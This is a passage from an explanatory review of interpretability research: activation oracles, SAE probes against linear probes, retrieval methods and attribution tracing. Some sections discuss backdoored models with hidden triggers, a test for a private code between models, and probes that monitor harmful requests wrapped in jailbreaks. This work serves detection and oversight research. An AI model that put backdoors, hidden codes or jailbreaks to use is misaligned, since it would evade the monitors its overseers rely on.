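Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied these errors by splitting descriptions into claims and checking each against the original text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and false claims were usually still related to the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued, although reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

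Repetition was a better guide, because claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes. But they could check only claims about the text, so it is unknown whether the same rule holds for claims about what the model believes or plans.

They also tested whether the two models had developed a private code, in which "white jacket" might stand for something else. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction, so there was little sign of such a code.

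Checking for repetition takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens.

### Recovering nearby text

An accurate description can still show nothing about the model's internal state. An oracle may describe the model as thinking about a drawer when it has only recovered the word "drawer" from the note. Researchers call this text inversion. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) designed tests in which text inversion would not help, and ran them on the released oracles for Qwen3 models.

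In one test, Qwen3 32B received two versions of a problem, one complete and one missing information needed to solve it. For example, one prompt gave a pool's length and width, and the other gave only its area. The researchers then found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that fitted the model's reasoning in both versions. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing information, and 59% of the time it reported that something was missing from a complete problem.

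The test depends on the activations at those phrases encoding whether the problem is complete, which a probe on the same activations could have checked. The researchers trained a probe in another test, of whether a user's stated preference had influenced the model's answer. It had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.60 for the oracle, but they evaluated the probe on its training data. When they asked the oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept giving 10 and 12, even when the correct answer was −8369.

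Even when text inversion could help, 49.4% of the oracle's answers were too vague or generic to be useful. The researchers also asked it why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, which fell to about 5% after they removed cases that another language model could solve from the preceding text. They then changed the earlier reasoning in 15 cases but kept the words at the point of measurement the same. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it was repeating a keyword from just before that point.

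The oracle's own knowledge is also a problem. Qwen3 models contain knowledge of events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but often give false answers or refuse to discuss them. An oracle made from Qwen3 has the same knowledge, and it sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the workshop version of the work, therefore recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

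The oracles did better on some tasks. When Jakkli and colleagues slightly steered the model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text. In the secret-word test, the word never appears in the text, so simple text inversion can't explain the results. The released oracles can therefore read some internal information, but they failed on several of the states safety researchers would most want to read.

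Better training data may help. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on text that the model under study had written, and avoided questions answerable by text inversion. They report modest but significant reductions in vagueness and invented details.

### Can an oracle tell when it is right?

An unreliable oracle would still be useful if researchers knew which of its answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested ways of measuring confidence on the secret-word task, using four oracles and 20 possible words. No method could be right more than 5% of the time without activations.

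The simplest method is to ask the oracle for a number from 0 to 100. Alternatives are to use the probability the oracle gives to its answer, or to ask the question 20 times and count how often the most common answer appears. In a forced choice, the researcher lists the 20 words and compares their probabilities. These are the AUROCs for separating correct answers from incorrect ones:

| Confidence measure | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
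|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes | 0.516 | 0.404 | 0.500 | 0.531 |
| Probability of its answer | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.666 | 0.905 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.724 | 0.887 |
| Forced choice | 0.940 | 0.936 | 0.922 | 0.959 |

The confidence score the Gemma 2 oracle writes is useless, because it was 100 almost every time although only 21.7% of the answers were correct. Agreement among 20 answers is a much better measure of confidence. It can also be calibrated by adjusting the randomness of the sampling, so that answers with 80% agreement are right about 80% of the time. Five secret words with known answers were enough to make this adjustment.

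Forced choice also made the oracles more accurate. The Gemma 2 oracle chose the right word 59.0% of the time, compared with 21.7% when it wrote freely. Its wrong free answers were often generic words such as "secret" or "password", which take probability away from the real answer. The oracle had therefore extracted more from the activations than its free answers showed. But a researcher looking for an unknown motive has no list of candidates, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend using the other two measures then to decide which answers to check first.

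### Looking up similar activations

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask whether researchers need to train a reader. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. Their agent, HARP, uses an ordinary language model, GPT-4o-mini. Given a new activation, HARP looks up the most similar stored ones, reads their texts and guesses a common theme. It then averages some of those activations to get a direction for the theme, removes that direction from the new activation, and searches again with what is left. A researcher can read the retrieved texts and check each step.

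The first task was to name five main concepts in a passage, given the average of its activations. HARP covered the passages' concepts 1.6 to 1.9 times as well as an SAE and an oracle. For summaries of bills in the US Congress, it did well only after the researchers added other legal documents to the database. Adding them took no training, which is an advantage of the method, but someone had to notice the gap first. The comparison probably put the oracle at a disadvantage, because Karvonen and colleagues had trained it on activations from individual tokens, not averages.

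HARP was also better at detecting a named concept when the negative examples were on a similar topic, with an AUROC of 0.856. The oracle scored 0.756 and the SAE 0.693. On secret words, contrary to the impression the paper's abstract gives, the oracle won:

| Test | HARP | Oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| User's gender | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The oracle's 80% is much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues reported, partly because this test also accepted related words, such as "fire" for "flame".

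Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that SAEs and oracles act as compressed databases of their training data and do not yet reveal much beyond it. Their results support this for topics and secret words, which a single lookup could often identify. In both cases, similar activations tend to come from texts about similar things. A stricter comparison would use Jakkli and colleagues' neutral phrases, where the words are the same and only the model's state differs.

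### What words may leave out

Some information in an activation may be hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model might respond to the trigger reliably without being able to name it, so a verbalizer built from the same model might not name it either. But a verbalizer may read information that the model encodes nonlinearly, which linear probes and SAEs could miss.

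De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, tested something close to the backdoor example. Given a direction, their system writes sample texts instead of a description. Its reward is the highest cosine similarity between that direction and the activations its text produces in the model under study. Anyone can check a sample by running it through the model, which isn't possible with a description of what an activation means. This check shows whether the text activates the direction, but a person or another model still has to decide what the samples have in common.

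The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a series of backdoors, each with a known direction that detects its trigger. From the direction, the system named the trigger in 69% of samples when it was a word with a clear theme, such as "Norway", but in none when it was a three-digit code. Those figures use whichever sign of the direction worked better, and pooling both signs gives 35% and 0%. Yet the modified model could distinguish the codes almost perfectly. The backdoors with numeric triggers went off on 95.3% of new prompts containing the right code and on 0.1% of prompts with other codes.

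## When is a targeted probe better than a broad recording?

A researcher who can name a concept and label examples of it can train a probe directly on a model's activations, or run the activations through an SAE first and train the probe on a few of its latents. In most comparisons so far, the direct (or "dense") probe has done better, although there was a good argument for using the SAE. A dense probe reads thousands of values and can pick up any faint pattern that happens to match the labels. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less room for that kind of error, which would help most when labels are scarce or wrong, or when the inputs change.

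### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with ordinary probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each text, they recorded the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. To build an SAE probe, they passed the activation through a Gemma Scope SAE, took the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They trained the ordinary probes on the original activations, using five methods that included logistic regression and a small neural network.

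The researchers wanted to know whether someone who already had the five ordinary methods would gain anything from a sixth. On each dataset, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and reported its AUROC on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. Here is how the rule works with made-up scores:

| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
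|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Adding the SAE probe lowers the reported result from 0.89 to 0.87, because it replaces logistic regression as the selected method. An extra method can make the result worse in this way if it scores well on the validation data by luck. If the researchers had chosen by test score, an extra method could never have lowered the result, and trying many SAEs would have produced an apparent improvement even if none was any better.

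With plenty of balanced data, the rule picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then reduced the training data to as few as two examples, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The rule then picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but average performance still did not improve.

The rule assumes that validation data resemble test data, which isn't true when labels are wrong or inputs change. The researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe under those conditions. Flipping up to half of the training labels did not give the SAE probe an advantage. On eight datasets with altered inputs, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, logistic regression generally did better.

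One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, because it was not active on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

The design may have slightly favoured ordinary probes. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every task because ordinary probes did best there. If a model represents a concept cleanly only at another layer, an ordinary dense probe can still combine many weak traces of it at layer 20, but a probe with 16 latents may not capture enough of them.

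### Stronger baselines

Researchers at Anthropic earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

But the ordinary probe was still reading only the last token. Taking the highest value of each residual-stream coordinate works poorly, which is unsurprising because those coordinates have no special status. The researchers therefore gave the ordinary probe a way to choose which tokens to read:

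score = Σ aₜ (v·hₜ), with aₜ proportional to e^(q·hₜ)

hₜ is the activation at token t. Training produces two directions, q, which sets each token's weight aₜ, and v, which detects the concept. The weights add up to 1. When this probe was included in the comparison, SAE probes performed best only 8.7% of the time, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

SAEs looked more useful for finding mistakes in the data, but they weren't necessary, because logistic regression flagged many of the same mislabelled sentences. In CoLA, a dataset that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single SAE latent seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, and many of its apparent errors were sentences with the wrong label. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with 25% of the original labels.

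The latent's one advantage was on the mislabelled sentences, where it was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the wrong labels. SAE training uses no labels, so the labelling errors could affect only which latent the researchers picked. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the latent must have been somewhat less accurate on the correctly labelled ones.

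### Harmful requests under new jailbreaks

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a test on a more practical task, detecting users' requests for harmful help even when they included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's refusals. Their probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The training data mixed harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and the researchers added four jailbreaks to some of the harmful ones. They also made harmless prompts out of harmful text, for example by asking how many words it contained. The final test used different datasets, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. A probe that had learned to recognise dangerous words or one style of jailbreak should do badly on this test.

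The dense probe was almost perfect. A probe on the best single latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on held-out examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes could use all the information the SAE had kept, without being limited to a few latents:

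| | Training data | Held-out data | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the dense probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| AUROC lost by reading the original SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| AUROC lost by reading the fine-tuned SAE's reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

The reconstruction worked nearly as well as the original on familiar data, but on new data it lowered the AUROC to about 0.95 or 0.96. A researcher who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the SAE had kept all the information relevant to harmful intent.

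The dense probe scored 0.999, so an SAE had almost no room to do better. The SAE also helped the researchers find a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the best latents for separating the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe might have learned them too and done worse on new data.

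The question-mark latent also shows a flaw in the argument for using few latents. An SAE can represent a spurious signal as cleanly as the target, so a probe restricted to a few latents may rely on the wrong ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the gap may also exist because the SAE lacks latents for important parts of harmful intent, or because the concept, as the datasets define it, is not a simple combination of anything the model represents.

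### Whether a question has an answer

An ordinary probe does not always have the advantage on new data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes could tell if Gemma 2 had enough information to answer a question. Most training examples paired a passage with a question that the passage might or might not answer. The tests on new data included equations. For example, a model can work out n / v if it is given n and v, but it can't work out n × t if it is given only n and u.

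At layer 31, ordinary probes were about 90% accurate on data like their training data, and the best single latents were about 80% accurate. Results on other data were mixed for both. Both did well on the equations. A few latents matched the ordinary probe on another set of passages, and some did considerably better on questions about celebrities, where the model had to know who the person was. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions.

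There were good latents for several of the new datasets, but they were not the ones the researchers had found with the original training data. Combining several latents improved accuracy on familiar data but did not beat the best single latent on new data. Part of the difficulty was therefore choosing the right latents. Yoo and Skapars had a similar problem with deception probes.

### Detecting and steering

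*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on hundreds of concepts using the two smaller Gemma 2 models. The two tasks were detecting a concept in text and steering, which means making a model include the concept in its answer. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and a user asks where to go today, a good response must mention the bridge, answer the question and read fluently. A language model scored the responses on all three criteria.

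Simple methods that read activations, including the difference between two averages, did best at detection. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, and fine-tuning the model came second. SAEs were not competitive at either task. In these tests, steering with an SAE meant picking the latent that best predicted the concept and raising its value, so a good result depended on one latent that both detected the concept and produced it.

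*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the ranking, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It evaluates steering with *AxBench*'s ratings at two layers of Gemma 2 9B, using data from several Stack Exchange forums. The paper selected its sample outputs at random but chose steering strengths that produced a visible effect, so the samples show what steering can do rather than how reliably it works. The ratings apply to what the model writes, so they don't affect *AxBench*'s result for detection.

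### Running costs

A company that wants to check every request also has to consider cost. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 values, a linear probe needs one multiplication per value. An SAE with 131,072 latents has to compare the activation with a separate list of 4,096 weights for each latent:

4,096 × 131,072 ≈ 537 million multiplications

For comparison, a model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 8 billion multiplications to process one token. These are the approximate costs of reading one token at one layer:

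| Measurement | Multiplications | Share of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 | 0.00005% |
| Probe on 16 chosen latents | 65,536 | 0.0008% |
| All 131,072 latents | 537 million | 7% |

Running an SAE of this size at all 32 layers of such a model would take about 17 billion multiplications per token, more than twice as many as running the model itself.

The second row shows that searching the latents takes much more computation than using them. A researcher who has chosen 16 latents from a JumpReLU SAE doesn't need to compute the other 131,056. With a TopK SAE, the researcher still has to compute all of them, because the SAE ranks them against each other.

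Probes can take even less compute if they read only some of the tokens. Smith and colleagues got comparable results by reading only the token that marks the end of the user's message. They expect developers to find many practical uses for linear probes as low-compute monitors of unsafe behaviour.

Smith and colleagues' probe needed 4,046 labelled training examples, and a probe for another concept would need a new set. An SAE needs no labels, but training even a modest one takes hours on a GPU. An SAE could be a reasonable choice for looking once at thousands of possible concepts, but someone who wants to check every conversation for one concept would prefer a probe.

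### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, generalise this distinction. SAEs did poorly in tasks where the researcher specified a concept to detect, steer towards or remove, but seemed promising in tasks where the aim was to discover concepts. For example, a researcher with thousands of headlines and their readership figures might want to know which properties of a headline predict its popularity. An SAE's latents provide a list of candidates, which for headlines included protests, economic inequality and cats.

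Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to information that an SAE loses. Smith and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. But the loss was negligible on familiar data, so lost information explains little about why a handful of latents sometimes do worse even there. Peng and colleagues also point out that there are many good ways to act on a known concept and far fewer ways to list unknown ones.

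The 2026 conference version, Peng, Movva and colleagues' *Position*, drops "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the title. Its abstract still makes much the same argument, that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones.

Discoveries made from activations can be about the data, while safety researchers usually want to discover something about the model. For example, finding out which properties of headlines attract readers is a discovery about headlines, and the activations are only a convenient way to represent the text. Smith and colleagues similarly found that their SAEs had been as useful for investigating datasets as for investigating models.

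A simple probe can also reveal a flaw in a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had a dataset of human and AI-written text in which one of the best latents responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, which a classifier could exploit without learning anything else about AI writing. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that the passages where it scored highest were also mostly punctuation.

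An SAE still has an advantage when the two classes differ in several ways. The probe combines the differences into one score, and its highest-scoring passages may show only the strongest. The SAE separates them into different latents, so a researcher might also notice the weaker ones. SAEs are also often more convenient because public websites already have descriptions of many latents.

### What the comparisons show about SAEs

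Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to judging SAEs by these experiments. Even if an SAE lost no information and every latent had a clear meaning, he doubts that a probe restricted to a few of its latents would necessarily generalise much better than an ordinary one. He thinks the experiments instead test the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, which could be false even if the SAE has found exactly the right concepts.

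He also argued that using a linear probe only as a classifier hardly counts as interpretability, because nobody examines the direction the probe learns. If such a probe works well enough for a task, then interpretability is less necessary for that task than people had thought, and people should not blame only SAEs.

Neel Nanda, who worked on both the 113-dataset comparison and the harmful-request test, replied in the same exchange that he had become less optimistic about SAEs because of several kinds of evidence together, including failures on other practical tasks, problems such as feature absorption, and the scarcity of convincing successes. He also thought that a complete and crisp decomposition should have detected harmful intent better. He would have been content if SAE probes had come close to ordinary ones, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the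 right concepts, either because the model doesn't use harmful intent as a concept or because the SAEs were bad at finding it.

Marks is right that a probe on a few latents can't separate these explanations. The probes on the SAE reconstruction are better evidence because they don't depend on the hypothesis that fewer concepts generalise better. These probes could use everything the SAE had kept and still lost 0.039 to 0.048 AUROC on new data. This is direct evidence that these particular SAEs left out information that mattered for the task, but it doesn't show whether the latents they did learn match the model's concepts.

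A reader of the DeepMind post also pointed out that the model may have its own concept that overlaps closely with "harmful intent" as the labellers understood it, but differs in some cases. An SAE that found the model's concept would be marked wrong in those cases, even though it had captured the concept accurately. The reader suggested testing whether latents predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, because that behaviour would then supply the labels.

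Marks thought a fairer test would have a person choose the probe's latents by reading their descriptions. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of this with a language model as the judge. For three of the tasks on which SAE probes transferred badly, they took the eight latents that best separated the classes and had OpenAI's o1 rank them by relevance. Using only the most relevant latent improved AUROC on altered inputs by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. In the third, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. The improvements were much smaller than the original drops. Choosing better latents also couldn't have helped if the relevant latent was inactive on the new inputs, as the one for "living room" was.

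The division between known and unknown concepts leaves out problems that researchers can describe but can't isolate with labelled data. In the exchange, Marks expected more of the value of interpretability to come from these problems than from discovering ones nobody anticipated, which he estimated at only about 35%. For example, a model might tell a user what it takes to be true, or what it thinks the user believes. Both concepts are easy to name, but it may be hard to collect examples where they differ and the correct label is certain. Combining probes with broad recordings is most attractive in cases like this.

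### Tracing a probe's score

One combination starts with a probe and uses recorded features to explain its score. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, call their version Concept-Targeted Attribution. It relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what an MLP does to its input:

MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here x is the MLP's input, each f is the strength of one feature, each d is the direction that feature adds to the output, and b is a constant. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, researchers can trace how much each feature contributes to later features and to a final number, usually the score of the next word. Palit and colleagues instead used the score of a linear probe, w·h, as the final number.

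Tracing a probe's score instead of an output word matters when a model represents something that it doesn't express. If a prompt says that a harassment report included an abusive message and that the platform then acted on it, the model may continue with a word such as "removed". Tracing a toxicity probe's score is meant to show how the model recognised the abuse, which tracing the word "removed" would not necessarily do.

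They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, multi-step reasoning and truthfulness, then traced both the probe's score and the next word for each prompt. They sorted the features into those that appeared only in the probe's trace, only in the word's trace, or in both, and removed one group at a time. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B, where "word changed" is how often the model's top choice for the next word changed:

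| Features removed | Toxicity score | Word changed | Truthfulness score | Word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.52 | 0% | 41.87 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's trace | 41.28 | 0% | 29.84 | 25% |
| Only in the word's trace | 101.82 | 100% | 41.84 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.50 | 38% | 2.93 | 67% |

Removing the features specific to the toxicity probe reduced its score by about 60% but never changed the next word. Palit and colleagues conclude that a model represents a concept and chooses its words through separate mechanisms. The last row suggests that these mechanisms overlap more than this conclusion implies. For both concepts, removing the shared features lowered the probe's score even more than removing the features specific to it, and often changed the next word too. The overlap was especially large for truthfulness.

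In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the truthfulness probe's score stayed at 0.11 after the features specific to it were removed. The traces may have missed the information the probe was using. A trace can include only features the transcoder learned, and errors in the transcoder carry over into the explanation.

For someone checking a probe, the most useful results are the descriptions of the features. Many of them look like spurious signals:

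| Probe | Feature in its trace | Likely reason it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Names of cities and countries | Many false statements put a city in the wrong country |
| Reasoning | Comparisons such as "formal or casual" | The reasoning questions often ask for a comparison |
| Sentiment | The same response to positive and negative reviews | It seems to detect that the text is a review |

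The feature for comparisons appeared in the traces of 71 reasoning prompts and in none of those for simple recall prompts. A researcher who saw only the reasoning probe's accuracy might think it detected a way of thinking, when part of that accuracy came from how the questions were phrased. The toxicity probe depended heavily on two first-layer features, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for slurs and strong expletives, so it may have trouble detecting hostility that is politely worded.

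Palit and colleagues also used the shape of a trace, such as how far a few features dominate it, to predict the accuracy of the probe at that layer. The predictions explained 84% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.84). However, they tested each prediction on a layer left out of training, while other layers for the same concept could remain in the training data. From the middle of the network onwards, traces at neighbouring layers were about 90% the same, so a good prediction for one layer may depend heavily on data from its neighbours. The study covered only four concepts, so it is unclear whether the method would work on a new one.

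### Removing a cue without labels for it

Once a trace or a list of latents has revealed a spurious signal, the usual remedy is to collect examples where that signal differs from the target. Marks and colleagues developed the SHIFT method for cases where nobody has such examples.

Suppose a classifier has to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, and every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman. The labels for profession and gender are identical, as truth and action were on Jayabahu's ally trials, so no method that relies on the labels alone can separate them. SHIFT breaks the classifier's activations into latents and identifies the ones that affect its decision. A person looks at what those latents respond to and removes the ones they judge to concern gender. The remaining latents serve as the classifier.

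The person's judgement replaces the missing labels. They need to know that gender should not matter and recognise a latent that represents it, but they don't need any biographies of female professors. Marks knows of only one other kind of technique that works under these conditions, which is concept bottleneck networks. Researchers build these networks from the start to make decisions through named concepts.

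The main demonstration of SHIFT used a dataset of biographies called Bias in Bios. That evidence is now weaker, because simply deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, without access to the model's activations. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought and is less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder ones. But he maintains that the argument for the method still holds, because some cues are not tied to particular words. For example, no list of words to delete would separate what a model represents as true from what it represents the user as believing.

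The faults of SAEs would also be a problem for SHIFT. If other latents have absorbed part of the gender signal, a person could remove every latent with "gender" in its description and still leave some of the signal in place. Checking for this would require biographies of male nurses and female professors, which SHIFT is meant to work without.

Another commenter asked Marks whether the situation would arise in practice, since people could put their interpretability effort into collecting better data instead. For professors and nurses, collecting more biographies is clearly easier. Collecting better data on a model's hidden beliefs is much harder, but a person would also have the most trouble judging which latents to remove in that case.
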